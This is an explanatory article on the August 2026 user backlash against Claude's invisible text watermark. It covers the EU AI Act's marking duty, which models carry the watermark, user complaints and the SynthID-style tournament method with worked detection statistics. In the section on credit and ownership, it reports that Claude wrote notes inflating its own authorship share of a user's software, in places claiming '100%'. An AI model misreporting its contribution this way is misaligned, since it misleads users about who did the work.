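# The user backlash against Claude's text watermark, August 2026

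## What Anthropic announced and what the law required

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, announced that Claude would add an invisible watermark to the text it generates. The company was responding to a European Union law, but it planned to apply the watermark in every country where it offers Claude. Some users objected at once, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Many of them feared that an employer, a client or a university could find out that they had written with AI. No publicly available Claude model was producing watermarked text yet, although several outlets reported that the watermarking had begun.

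### Watermark, classifier and file label

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When several tokens would work equally well, the model picks one at random. A text watermark uses a secret key to make those choices, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. Anyone who has the key can test for the pattern with a detector, which estimates how likely it is that Claude helped produce a text. Anthropic explained in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the method adds no hidden characters and stores nothing about the user, their organisation or the chat.

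An AI text classifier, such as Pangram, needs no key. It guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text. Anthropic's examples of telltale style are the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Because a classifier looks only at style, it can flag a person who happens to write that way. It can also flag text from any company's model, watermarked or not, so users who left Claude for another chatbot to escape the watermark could still have their text flagged. Classifiers were already spreading before the watermark. The newsletter platform Substack had recently built Pangram's software into its service, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

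Claude labels images and other files by attaching a short, cryptographically signed note to the file's metadata, stating that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use to record where a picture came from. The label does not change the picture itself, and anyone can read it with a free tool, but a screenshot or a change of format can remove it. Text copied from a chat window into an email has no metadata to hold such a label, so a mark that stays with the text has to be in the wording.

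### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 50, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and place them on the European market, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The provision does not mention watermarks or prescribe any other method.

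Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the start. Systems already on the market had to do so from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave them the four extra months. Text generated before 2 August does not have to be marked retroactively. National authorities do most of the enforcing, but the EU's AI Office has jurisdiction where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with its Claude apps. In either case, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

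The method comes from the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible marks. Anthropic does the same with file labels and text watermarks. Very short texts are exempt from the watermarking requirement. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* puts the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words.

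Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that stays out is still bound by Article 50(2) and has to prove its compliance by other means, probably while answering more questions from regulators. Signatories get a recognised way to show compliance but have to accept all the commitments in their section. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* rules out signing up to single commitments, though it allows signatories to withdraw. Anthropic therefore had some freedom in July, when it decided whether to sign. Once it had signed, leaving text unmarked would have meant breaking a commitment or withdrawing from the Code.

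The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent firms. Those that signed the section for providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the main alternatives to Claude had taken on the same commitments, though their progress in carrying them out may have varied.

Article 50 requires much less of the people who use these systems. "Deployers", broadly organisations and professionals who use AI in their work, must label AI text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Personal, non-professional use is outside the Act. A job application, a memo to a client or a term paper would not normally need a label. Any trouble over undisclosed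 AI use in such a text would come from the rules of the employer, the client or the university.

California's own transparency law took effect the same week, but it did not require Claude's text watermark, though some readers may have thought it did. The law applies to large generative systems and covers images, video and audio, but not text, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out.

### The exemption for editing

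An early worry in the press was about people who write their own text and use Claude only to tidy it. Axios warned on 12 August that communications teams could put an AI signature on press releases that humans had drafted. The Act's marking duty, however, does not apply "to the extent" that a system only helps with standard editing, or where it leaves the user's input and its meaning substantially unchanged.

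The European Commission wrote guidelines to interpret those words, and one of its press releases gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the final text also exempts minor stylistic polishing and, as a late addition, translation. According to another firm, William Fry, the duty still covers summaries and paraphrasing that changes meaning, style or structure. The guidelines were still provisional when the duty began. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved their content but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. They apply only once adopted, but the exemption is in the Act itself and does not depend on them.

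So the exemption could have covered proofreading. If someone gives Claude a finished letter and asks it to correct the commas, the law lets the provider leave the result unmarked. But using the exemption would have been awkward, because the phrase "to the extent" ties it to what the system is doing at the time. A user can ask for corrected commas and then, in the same chat, for a new closing paragraph, and Anthropic would have had to tell these requests apart. The exemption also doesn't forbid providers from marking exempt text. Anthropic chose to apply the watermark at the level of the model, across all tasks.

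This choice goes furthest beyond the law for translation. The guidelines exempt translation, but Anthropic has confirmed that Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. The guidelines also place source code outside the duty, but the watermark can still affect arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments. For proofreading in the strict sense, the difference may matter little in practice, because nearly all the words remain the writer's and Anthropic expects that the corrections will often be too few for the watermark to be detected.

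### From the help page to the older models

Anthropic disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text in a help-centre article, without a product announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) dates the article to Monday 10 August. The press reported it the next day. The company wrote that models launched on or after 2 August would mark text from their first day, and that it was working to add the mark to earlier models.

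The protest started within a day or two. Around 12 August, TechRadar ran an article with a headline quoting a prediction that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers". It later changed the headline to *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'*. On 14 August Anthropic published a longer explanation, which answered questions about quality, price, privacy and proofreading. It began, "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark."

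By then, some accounts described the watermark as already in use. On 12 August, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had begun watermarking. *Anthropic is watermarking text generated by Claude to comply with EU law* (Moon, 2026) used the present tense a day after Anthropic had written "future". Barnes & Thornburg told its clients that Anthropic "is now putting" a watermark on Claude's text. All three writers may have taken 2 August for the day the marking started. In Anthropic's plan, that date separated models that would carry the mark at launch from models that would get it later.

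The first group was still empty during the protest. The newest model at the time was Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated 24 July, nine days before the cut-off. Anthropic's next release, on 1 September, was Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with two levels of safeguards. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that their output carried the watermark, and TechSpot called them the first new Claude models to include it. Digital Citizen's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Add Invisible Watermarks* adds that they were the first models Anthropic had released since 2 August.

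Nearly everyone was using older models in August. Keverenge (2026) reported on 11 August, in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, that existing models would not support marking immediately. Around 13 August, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni pointed out in GeekWire that text from older models would come back "clean" from a check. Anthropic wrote on 14 August that it would extend the watermark to these models "over the coming months".

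No public Claude model was producing watermarked text when users began to cancel. This conclusion rests on Anthropic's statements and the release calendar, because the detector was not yet available in August and nobody outside the company could test for the watermark. Anthropic did mention testing watermarked output internally, and users would not have noticed a trial on live traffic. But no report describes such a trial, and Anthropic had little reason to hide an early start when the law required watermarking by December. The people who cancelled in mid-August were reacting to an announcement. The text they had written with Claude until then carried no watermark, and any change they noticed in its prose that month must have had another cause.

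Anthropic took until the legal deadline of 2 December to extend the watermark to older models. On 13 November, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still showed four models without a text watermark. By 3 December, its model table showed none.

| Claude models | Text watermark on 13 November 2026 | Text watermark on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
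| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, but reliable only at default settings | Yes, but reliable only at default settings |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes, but reliable only at default settings |
| Opus 3 | Not in the table | Yes, but reliable only at default settings |

The temperature, top_p and top_k settings control how freely a model picks among the likely next tokens. If a developer changes them on Opus 3, 4.5 or 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, or Haiku 4.5, the text may not be reliably watermarked.

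### Products, countries and the missing opt-out

Because the model itself adds the watermark, it appears in every product that runs on a supported model. Anthropic lists the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Tag and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Text is also watermarked when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A person can therefore produce watermarked text without a Claude account, by using another company's writing tool that runs on Claude. File labels appear only on platforms that offer Claude's file-making features.

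The mark applies worldwide. Anthropic says this is because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep looking at alternatives. The United Nations University's analysis describes the worldwide scope as a choice, because Article 50(2) does not require companies to mark answers written for users in Singapore or São Paulo. It suggests that one worldwide system was probably cheaper to build and test than two.

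The Act covers a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU, and text crosses borders easily. But according to Faegre Drinker's account of the guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable downstream use should not by itself bring a provider into scope. On that reading, the law did not require Anthropic to mark an American user's letter to an American employer.

Users could not opt out of the watermark. Barnes & Thornburg describes it as having no visible label and no off switch, and neither Anthropic's help page nor its 14 August post offers free or paying users a way to disable it. From September, Anthropic opened its detector in a private preview to selected kinds of organisation, including regulators, news media and educational institutions.

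## What users said: posts and interviews

Software developers and editors were among the first to object to the watermark, on X and Reddit, according to Greater Belize's *Claude’s New Watermark Has Users Seeing Red*. Business Insider's *Claude users are canceling their subscriptions, citing Anthropic’s new AI watermark*, on which much of the later coverage drew, reported that by Friday 14 August dozens of people had written on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, giving the watermark as a reason. Business Insider also interviewed four people who said they had left, some of whom supplied confirmation of the cancellation.

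Many of the posts were short and angry. The Korean article *클로드 이용자 상대 음모”…앤트로픽 AI 워터마크 도입에 ‘구독취소’ 반발* (한, 2026) quoted users who called the plan a conspiracy against innocent Claude users and threatened to cancel. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reported that John Ennis, a maths and AI influencer, posted a screenshot of his cancellation on 15 August and gave Anthropic's "ridiculous watermark idea" as a reason. Some people who said they had cancelled also cited a recent Wall Street Journal article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive, according to Gizmodo, so a post that mentions the watermark doesn't prove that it was the deciding reason.

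Some better-known objectors gave fuller reasons, and Complex's *Claude Could Put an Invisible AI Watermark on Writing You Wrote Yourself* collected several of them. Peter Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown Law, wrote that if he understood the policy, a copy edit by Claude would "watermark my (human written, AI-copy edited) text as AI", which seemed ridiculous to him. The political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates much of her writing and uses AI to clean up the transcript, expected the change to "make Claude a lot less useful for users like me". The cryptographer Ian Miers argued that a watermark cannot show whether a person wrote a text with some help or a model wrote it alone, and that the idea of purely human text was outdated by 2026.

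### The Business Insider interviews

凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, gives each interviewee's job, use of Claude and reason for leaving. All four had subscribed to Claude Max, a plan for heavy individual users that starts at $100 a month.

Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, used Claude for nearly everything, mainly coding apps and tools but also research and revision at work. The watermark made him uneasy, and he cancelled on Wednesday 12 August. He worried that the mark would stay in a text whose content was his own, even if Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling, corrected the citations or lightly summarised a paragraph. That could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI. He was moving to the code editor Cursor and Grok 4.6 for programming, and to Grok Bot for managing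 his work and personal affairs. Complex pointed out that xAI, the company behind Grok, had not signed the Code of Practice.

Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, cancelled on Tuesday 11 August, the day after the help page appeared, and called the watermark his main reason. He used AI for code reviews and translations. He feared that if code he delivered carried an AI mark, the client might question who had written it or invoke a penalty clause in the contract. He took the watermark as a signal to look at Chinese AI providers and learn to use other models.

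Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, US, used Claude to create documentation for businesses. He cancelled on 12 August, and the watermark was a major factor. He complained that if he wrote the material himself and used Claude only for edits, "they add the watermark anyway". Business Insider's report, as 凤凰网 relays it, does not name the service he chose instead.

The fourth interviewee, Stevan Bogosavljević, a senior software engineer from Montenegro, cancelled in July, before the watermark became an issue. He left because he thought the service had got worse, Anthropic limited access to its best models, and he saw stronger alternatives. The watermark confirmed his decision. He didn't want an invisible mark in professional code for clients, where it could raise questions about authorship, compliance or the client's own policies.

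The article also named Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, a software engineer who founded the digital agency Directa. He cancelled that week too, but because he objected to depending on a single supplier. He argued that a company that builds its workflow on proprietary software has to accept whatever rules the supplier later adds, and he gave the watermark as an example.

These accounts show that a few customers objected to the watermark strongly enough to cancel subscriptions of at least $100 a month within two days. They are poor evidence of how common this was, because Business Insider looked for people who had cancelled, and satisfied customers rarely announce that they are staying. The interviewees were also unusual in being heavy users who mostly worked with code. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) likewise treats the evidence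 as proof of individual cancellations and a backlash, but not of a material loss of subscribers. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations.

The posts probably overstate how many customers were angry. They may also understate how many of the angry customers were hiding their AI use, since a person who hides it from a client or a teacher has a good reason not to write about it on X.

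### Hiding AI use from someone who forbids it

The complaints are easier to sort if we ask how each user would feel about a watermark that showed exactly how much of a text Claude wrote. A writer who fears a false accusation would welcome it. A student who hands in Claude's essay as his own would dislike it even more than the real one, and he is the clearest example of someone who wants AI writing to be undetectable.

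Gizmodo, summarising Business Insider's story, wrote that some users admit they don't want clients and school faculty to detect AI-generated work when they expect a human to have done it, but hardly anyone said so openly. In 凤凰网's account, the interviewees sound more guarded. Some disliked a lasting mark on their work and worried that traces of their AI use would turn up in client projects. None said they submit Claude's text where AI is forbidden. Villarroya came closest, but his case depends on rules he did not describe. If an institution bans all AI, a detector that flags a Claude translation would expose a real breach, but if it bans only AI authorship, the same result could get an honest person into trouble.

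Most of the evidence for this motive comes from onlookers. In *This Is Fine*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post whose author thought people were mostly upset that others would learn Claude had produced their final text. Mowshowitz agrees that many people want to be able to pass off AI writing as their own, or at least want nobody to be able to prove it. He adds that they seldom say so and are often not fully aware of it. A commenter under Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* argued that because there is "real money in the ability to lie about this", people will want to do it whether or not they admit it.

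That is plausible but hard to check against what people posted, because someone who truthfully denies having the motive and someone who conceals it will write much the same thing.

### Looking like a cheat after proofreading

Harrell, Sen and Echols had a different concern. They said they do the writing and Claude tidies it, and they feared a mark would mislead other people about Claude's role. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) called this a primary concern among subscribers, especially professionals who use Claude for supporting tasks such as proofreading, summarising documents and checking references.

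Michael Lopp, who writes about managing engineers, objected to the watermark at length on 13 August in Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026). He had used Claude for editing, research and data work on a new book and on a new edition of an older one, and he says he wrote the text himself. He was "furious" after reading up on the plan. Proofreading, translation and summaries could all leave a mark, and so could a critique if he pasted a phrase from Claude's reply into his draft. He decided to keep Claude's text and images out of his projects, began looking for another tool for all his writing-related work and prepared to cancel his Max subscription. But he didn't object to a watermark on software he builds with Claude Code, because he doesn't claim to have written it.

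Lopp told his readers what he uses AI for and accepted a mark on work that Claude had done, so he clearly wasn't asking for undetectable AI writing. But their replies suggest that even an accurate mark could put some of them off his work. One reader compared any amount of AI in a creative text to watered-down beer. Another gets frustrated on finding that AI has "barely grazed" a book, and suggested going back to a human editor. For readers like these, it makes little difference whether Claude wrote a paragraph or corrected its commas. Others were relaxed about the mark. One thought that short passages hold too little signal to worry about, and another saw no downside for anyone who doesn't claim to have written what a model produced.

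Fiction writers had similar worries about their reputations. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the law professor Lilian Edwards describes pushback from small businesses and Reddit users, who argued that the watermark might go further than the AI Act requires. Some writers feared that a misleading mark could ruin them when feeling against AI "slop", or low-effort machine-made content, was strong. Edwards has limited sympathy. She sees what other people conclude from a watermark as more a problem of social norms than Anthropic's fault, and she advises anyone whose reputation could not survive a watermark to avoid even partial use of Claude.

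One critic, a Slashdot commenter, advised worried writers to ask the model for criticisms and suggestions and then correct the original themselves. Mowshowitz gives the same advice, because correcting by hand keeps Claude's wording out of the text. Another commenter asked whether people retype every word that a spellchecker corrects. Correcting by hand works well for a handful of typos, but it would not help Sen much, because she needs the model to turn a rough transcript into readable prose.

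Harrell, Sen and Lopp objected before Anthropic explained on 14 August that detection works poorly on small samples. When they objected, they had only the help page, which warned that proofread text might carry the mark. Lopp added the new information to his post on 15 August, including the point about light edits, but kept his complaint that nobody could opt out.

### Marks in client code

Business Insider put a developer's fear of client complaints directly under its headline. Any trouble for Rajtmajer and Bogosavljević would come from a paying client, who might have a contract to enforce. Whether they wanted to hide anything depends on the contract. If a client has banned AI or asked for disclosure, keeping the mark out of the code conceals a breach. If the contract doesn't mention AI, an unexpected mark could still start an argument about who did the work, and a developer could reasonably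 want to avoid that.

Neither man described his contracts. Rajtmajer said he used Claude for reviews and translations, and a review that only points out errors leaves none of Claude's wording in the code. Code outside the comments would also leave little room for a watermark. He may therefore have overestimated the risk. But he could not have tested the watermark in the week of the announcement, and a freelancer has more to lose from one angry client than from changing his AI provider.

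### Dyslexic and second-language writers

According to Complex, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, said that writers with dyslexia can depend on the kind of clean-up Sen described. A reader of Josh Bernoff's blog said AI has made it easier for neurodivergent people to take part in working life, and asked what happens if a label discredits everything they produce. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes a non-native English speaker who asks Claude to put their hard-won research ideas into fluent English.

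All three examples are about other people. The researcher is hypothetical, and the commenters write about dyslexic or neurodivergent users as a group without saying they belong to it. The problem is plausible, but these sources don't show that any such users cancelled.

This group is also the hardest to classify. Even a watermark that showed exactly how much Claude wrote would not help the researcher, because Claude did choose most of the English words. Until readers care more about where the ideas came from than about who phrased them, the researcher has an honest reason to want AI wording to go unnoticed. A dyslexic writer may have another reason, since explaining the watermark could mean disclosing a disability.

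### Credit and ownership

Some users felt that the watermark would deny them credit for their own work. A technology consultant who posts on Slashdot as kmleon had built software with his own AI tool and asked Claude only to do some testing. He later found notes in which Claude claimed to have created or co-authored parts of his work, in some places "100%". He counted about a dozen from the past year, most of them from recent weeks. These were ordinary readable credit lines, unrelated to the text watermark. Slashdot still ran his story together with the watermark news, and one could easily feed suspicion about the other. Bogosavljević also disliked the thought of anyone attributing his code to Claude.

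Kmleon wanted accurate credit, and an exact record of Claude's share would have suited him. It might not have suited a Reddit user quoted by Monash Lens, who had supplied "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and regarded Claude as just the tool. If Claude wrote the sentences, this user's claim to authorship rests on having directed the work. That may be fair, as film directors make a similar claim. But readers who assume that the named author chose the words would still be mistaken, and a user who doesn't want them corrected wants AI writing that nobody can detect.

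The watermark itself settles nothing about ownership. It is evidence that Claude processed a text, whoever owns it.

### An EU rule for customers elsewhere

One user on X, quoted by Gizmodo, asked why a "non EU citizen" with a paid subscription should have to watermark his work. Mowshowitz found a wider version of this complaint, which is less about the watermark than the precedent. These users worry that if a European rule can change what Claude writes for an American, the next rule might restrict what Claude may say. Mowshowitz shares some of that concern about censorship but thinks the watermark is harmless. He also notes that a market as large as the EU has always had some influence over products sold elsewhere.

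Mowshowitz quotes Eleanor Berger's reply to an online survey. Berger was not worried about the watermark's effects, but she objected to paying for output that a company had altered for purposes other than hers, and said that more of this would draw her towards open models. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), objected to any interference with word choice and wrote that the issue went beyond people passing off AI text as their own. Rivera Martínez's complaint about dependence on one supplier is similar to Berger's. All three objected to control over the product, so their objections did not depend on having a secret to protect, and a more precise watermark would not have won them over.

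Mowshowitz thinks that dislike of Anthropic was the main cause of the anger and that people added their other complaints to it. He also cites a quick survey in which most of the concern seemed to be doubt about the method. A poll of people who follow arguments about AI online can't represent Claude's customers, but it is a reason not to assume that fear of exposure was the main concern.

### "Busted": the press and the critics

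Before Business Insider published its interviews, much of the press had assumed that users objected because they feared being caught using AI. Byoviral's *Claude Users Can’t Opt Out Of New Watermarks* (2026), a digest of coverage from 12 August, quotes an earlier Business Insider line that the watermark could "decimate some people’s dreams of writing AI novels undetected". According to the same digest, The Telegraph presented the watermark as a way to expose cheating. AInauten's *People Horrified That They’ll Be Busted Now That Anthropic Is Watermarking AI* reproduces Futurism's headline. FinanzNachrichten opened its German report of 13 August, *Claude* (2026), with users' fear that their AI use would soon be easier to detect.

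The people Business Insider then interviewed did not fit this picture well. None was a novelist or a student, and two, Villarroya and Echols, talked mainly about text they had written themselves. Complex and Ubergizmo gave more space to that side of the protest. Forbes, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, described users "panicking" that AI-assisted writing would bear a "scarlet letter", and asked whether media companies were normalising AI while stigmatising its output. There was no count of posts by motive, so each outlet chose whether the story was about people who feared exposure or people who feared a false accusation.

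Some supporters of the watermark accused people who objected to it of wanting to deceive. "The only reason you wouldn’t want [watermarks] is to lie to people," wrote a Reddit commenter quoted by Monash Lens. Bernoff, a writer and editor, argued in *Why AI text watermarks — like Claude’s — are a great tool against slop* that anyone who objects is asking to share AI-generated content without identifying it, and that no legitimate writer should have a problem with the watermark. That argument applies to people who want to present Claude's sentences as their own, but not to Lopp, who openly uses AI for proofreading. One of Bernoff's readers asked whether a text that is 90% human becomes AI-generated because the writer accepted a few of Claude's verbs.

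Aadit Sheth, co-founder of an executive communications firm called The Narrative Company, defended the watermark without accusing anyone. He wrote on X that audiences should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's own thinking. That is a reasonable wish, but a watermark in the wording can't show whose thinking the words reflect. The second-language researcher's paper would carry the mark even though the thinking was all her own.

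Mowshowitz and Edwards were struck that Google had started watermarking Gemini's text years earlier without a comparable protest. A Gemini user who passes off AI writing as their own runs much the same risk of exposure, so if fear of exposure explained the anger, Google should have faced some of it too. Mowshowitz concludes that people were angry at Anthropic in particular. Alternatively, many Gemini users may never have heard of the watermark.

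## How Anthropic explained the watermark and how the method works

On Friday 14 August 2026, four days after the help page went up, Anthropic explained how Claude would mark its text. Its main example was an unfinished sentence, "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Readers rarely mind which. Anthropic wrote that the watermark makes the choice using the key and the few words before the gap, instead of a random number. Claude may still write "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next.

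Anthropic compared this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random digit, instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knew pi and had a list of the moves could work out afterwards where they came from.

On the help page, Anthropic had called the watermark "imperceptible" and promised that it would not change the meaning, quality or readability of a reply, but had not explained how the mark got into the text. John Gruber, who took the promise literally, wrote on Daring Fireball that he had first guessed that the mark consisted of invisible Unicode characters, because he saw no other way to mark a text without changing its wording. Anthropic also had not told users on the page whether a mark could be traced to them, whether it would make Claude slower or more expensive, or why it applied outside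 Europe. It answered all three questions in the post, but on 3 December the help page still did not name an algorithm.

Some of the assurances in the post are easy to check. Since the first watermarked models came out in September, anyone has been able to inspect the character codes of a reply and see that it contains no hidden characters. The watermark also adds no tokens, so customers who pay by the token pay the same as before.

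Anthropic says that its watermark and key don't identify anyone, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published method. The method ties a text to a key, and a company could in principle give each customer a different key and use the watermark to trace who generated a text.

Anthropic wrote that the watermark does not change users' ownership rights under its terms. It also said it could not yet limit the watermark by region, which puzzled some technical readers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that the method acts only while the model produces text and needs no retraining, so Anthropic could have switched it on for European users alone. A reader reminded him that the AI Act also covers output used inside the EU.

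Reporters drew different lessons from the post. Gizmodo found the explanation fascinating and said people would find it harder to pass off AI text as their own. It simplified the pi analogy by saying Anthropic had compared the key to pi, whereas Anthropic had used pi to stand for the source of the moves. It also simplified detection by writing that a detector "will be sure" about a long text, though Anthropic spoke only of likelihood. Anthropic had tried to reassure people who use Claude for proofreading, but Gizmodo saw a warning that the watermark might still appear. Android Authority stressed the limits of detection, and Montti (2026) put the weaknesses in the headline, *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated*.

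### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

Anthropic said its method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2024 and uses in Gemini. Anthropic traced the underlying idea to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI.

In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson proposed replacing the random number with the output of a cryptographic function that only the key holder can compute. When several tokens were equally likely under OpenAI's model GPT, the server would pick the one with the highest value of a secret function g. The pick would look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key could add up g over the text and see that the total was much too high for chance. Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable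 signal.

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's watermarking method. One reason, he recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment*, was the fear that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. He describes Google's method as "extremely similar" to his own.

The main difference is in how the token gets picked. SynthID-Text uses a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out in these steps:

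1. A hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random, combines the key with the last four tokens of the text. The result is the seed for the next token.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score g of 0 or 1, as if by the toss of a coin. Each layer of the tournament has its own set of scores.
3. The program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three layers needs eight, and a likely word can enter several times.
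4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In each pair the one with the higher g wins, and chance settles a tie. The winners meet again in the next layer, under the next set of scores.
5. The last candidate left becomes the next token, and the process starts again with a new seed.

Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers in most of their experiments. Thirty layers would take more than a billion candidates for every token, but a program can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly and draw a single token. Watermarking this way added 0.57% to the time per token on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, which supports Anthropic's claim that customers won't notice a difference in speed.

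The tournament is still partly random, because ordinary random numbers choose the candidates and the key only decides which one wins. In Anthropic's Monopoly game, every move would match a digit of pi. A closer comparison would be a game in which the digits of pi mark some numbers as preferred for each turn, and the player rolls twice and keeps the preferred roll. No single move would prove that pi was used, but over a long game the preferred numbers would come up more often than expected by chance.

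The published algorithm does not measure how much a choice matters, although Anthropic spoke of "low-stakes choices". It runs at every token and has an effect wherever the model gives more than one token a real chance. Choosing between "grey" and "overcast" is harmless, but if the model gave two dates for a battle a real chance, the key would also help determine which one appeared. The reader would be no worse off, because an unwatermarked model would have chosen the date using a random number.

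For each token in a text, the detector recomputes the seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, then looks up the token's g scores. It averages these scores over the whole text. Someone who writes without Claude cannot know which tokens have a score of 1, so their average should be close to 0.5. Claude's average should be higher, because the tournament favours tokens with a score of 1. The detector needs neither the language model nor a record of anyone's chats. Text watermarked with a different key also averages about 0.5, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini.

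### One layer with two candidates

Anthropic has not published how many tournament layers Claude uses or how its detector weighs them, as Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* pointed out on 20 August. The figures below come from the simplest version of the tournament, with one layer and two candidates. They show how the signal depends on the text, but do not estimate how Anthropic's detector performs.

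Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. Half the time, the two candidates are the same word, so the winner's g is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and averages 0.5. When the candidates differ, the winner's g is 0 only if both words have a g of 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.75. Overall, the g of the word Claude writes averages 0.625.

The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities. If p is the probability of each possible token, the chance of drawing the same token twice is the sum of the squares, Σp². The expected score is therefore

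expected g = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σp²).

The term in brackets measures how much choice the model has for the next word. It is 0.5 for two equally likely words and approaches 1 when many words are equally likely, which raises the expected score towards 0.75. If one word has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the expected score is only about 0.505. After "2 + 2 =", where "4" is almost certain, the expected score would be even closer to 0.5.

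To judge a whole text, a statistician compares the average with the spread that chance alone would produce. For a text of T tokens, the usual measure is

z = 2√T × (average g − 0.5).

A text without the watermark should have a z near 0, and only about one in 30,000 would reach 4 by chance. If every token were an even choice between two words, a watermarked text would need about 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, to reach a z of 4. If every choice were 99-to-1, it would need about 163,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

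Additional layers make the detector more sensitive, though each one helps less than the last. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how a layer changes the probabilities. For two equally likely words, it gives an expected score of 0.625 in the first layer, about 0.609 in the second and about 0.597 in the third. The score falls because the first layer has already made one word more likely, so the choice left to the second is less even. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the same weakening affects every watermark of this layered, non-distorting kind. Three layers would still cut the 256 tokens to about 110.

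The real detector may not use a plain average. Dathathri and colleagues describe other ways of scoring a text, including a detector trained on examples. But *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score to test SynthID-Text, because the trained detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Assuming an even choice at every token makes detection look easier than it is. Most words in a sentence follow from grammar or from what the writer has already said, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. Training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Claude may well leave less room for a watermark at each token than the models in the published experiments did.

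### Proofreading, translation, code and short texts

This model can be used to test what Anthropic told worried users on 14 August. In the table, some tokens are assumed to be even choices between two words and all the others are assumed to be fixed. The shares of even choices are only illustrative.

| Text | Tokens | Free choices | z with one layer | z with three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread letter | 1,000 | 30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
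| Code with comments | 1,000 | 100 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Translation | 1,000 | 250 | 1.98 | 3.03 |
| New essay | 1,000 | 500 | 3.95 | 6.05 |
| Short email | 150 | 75 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

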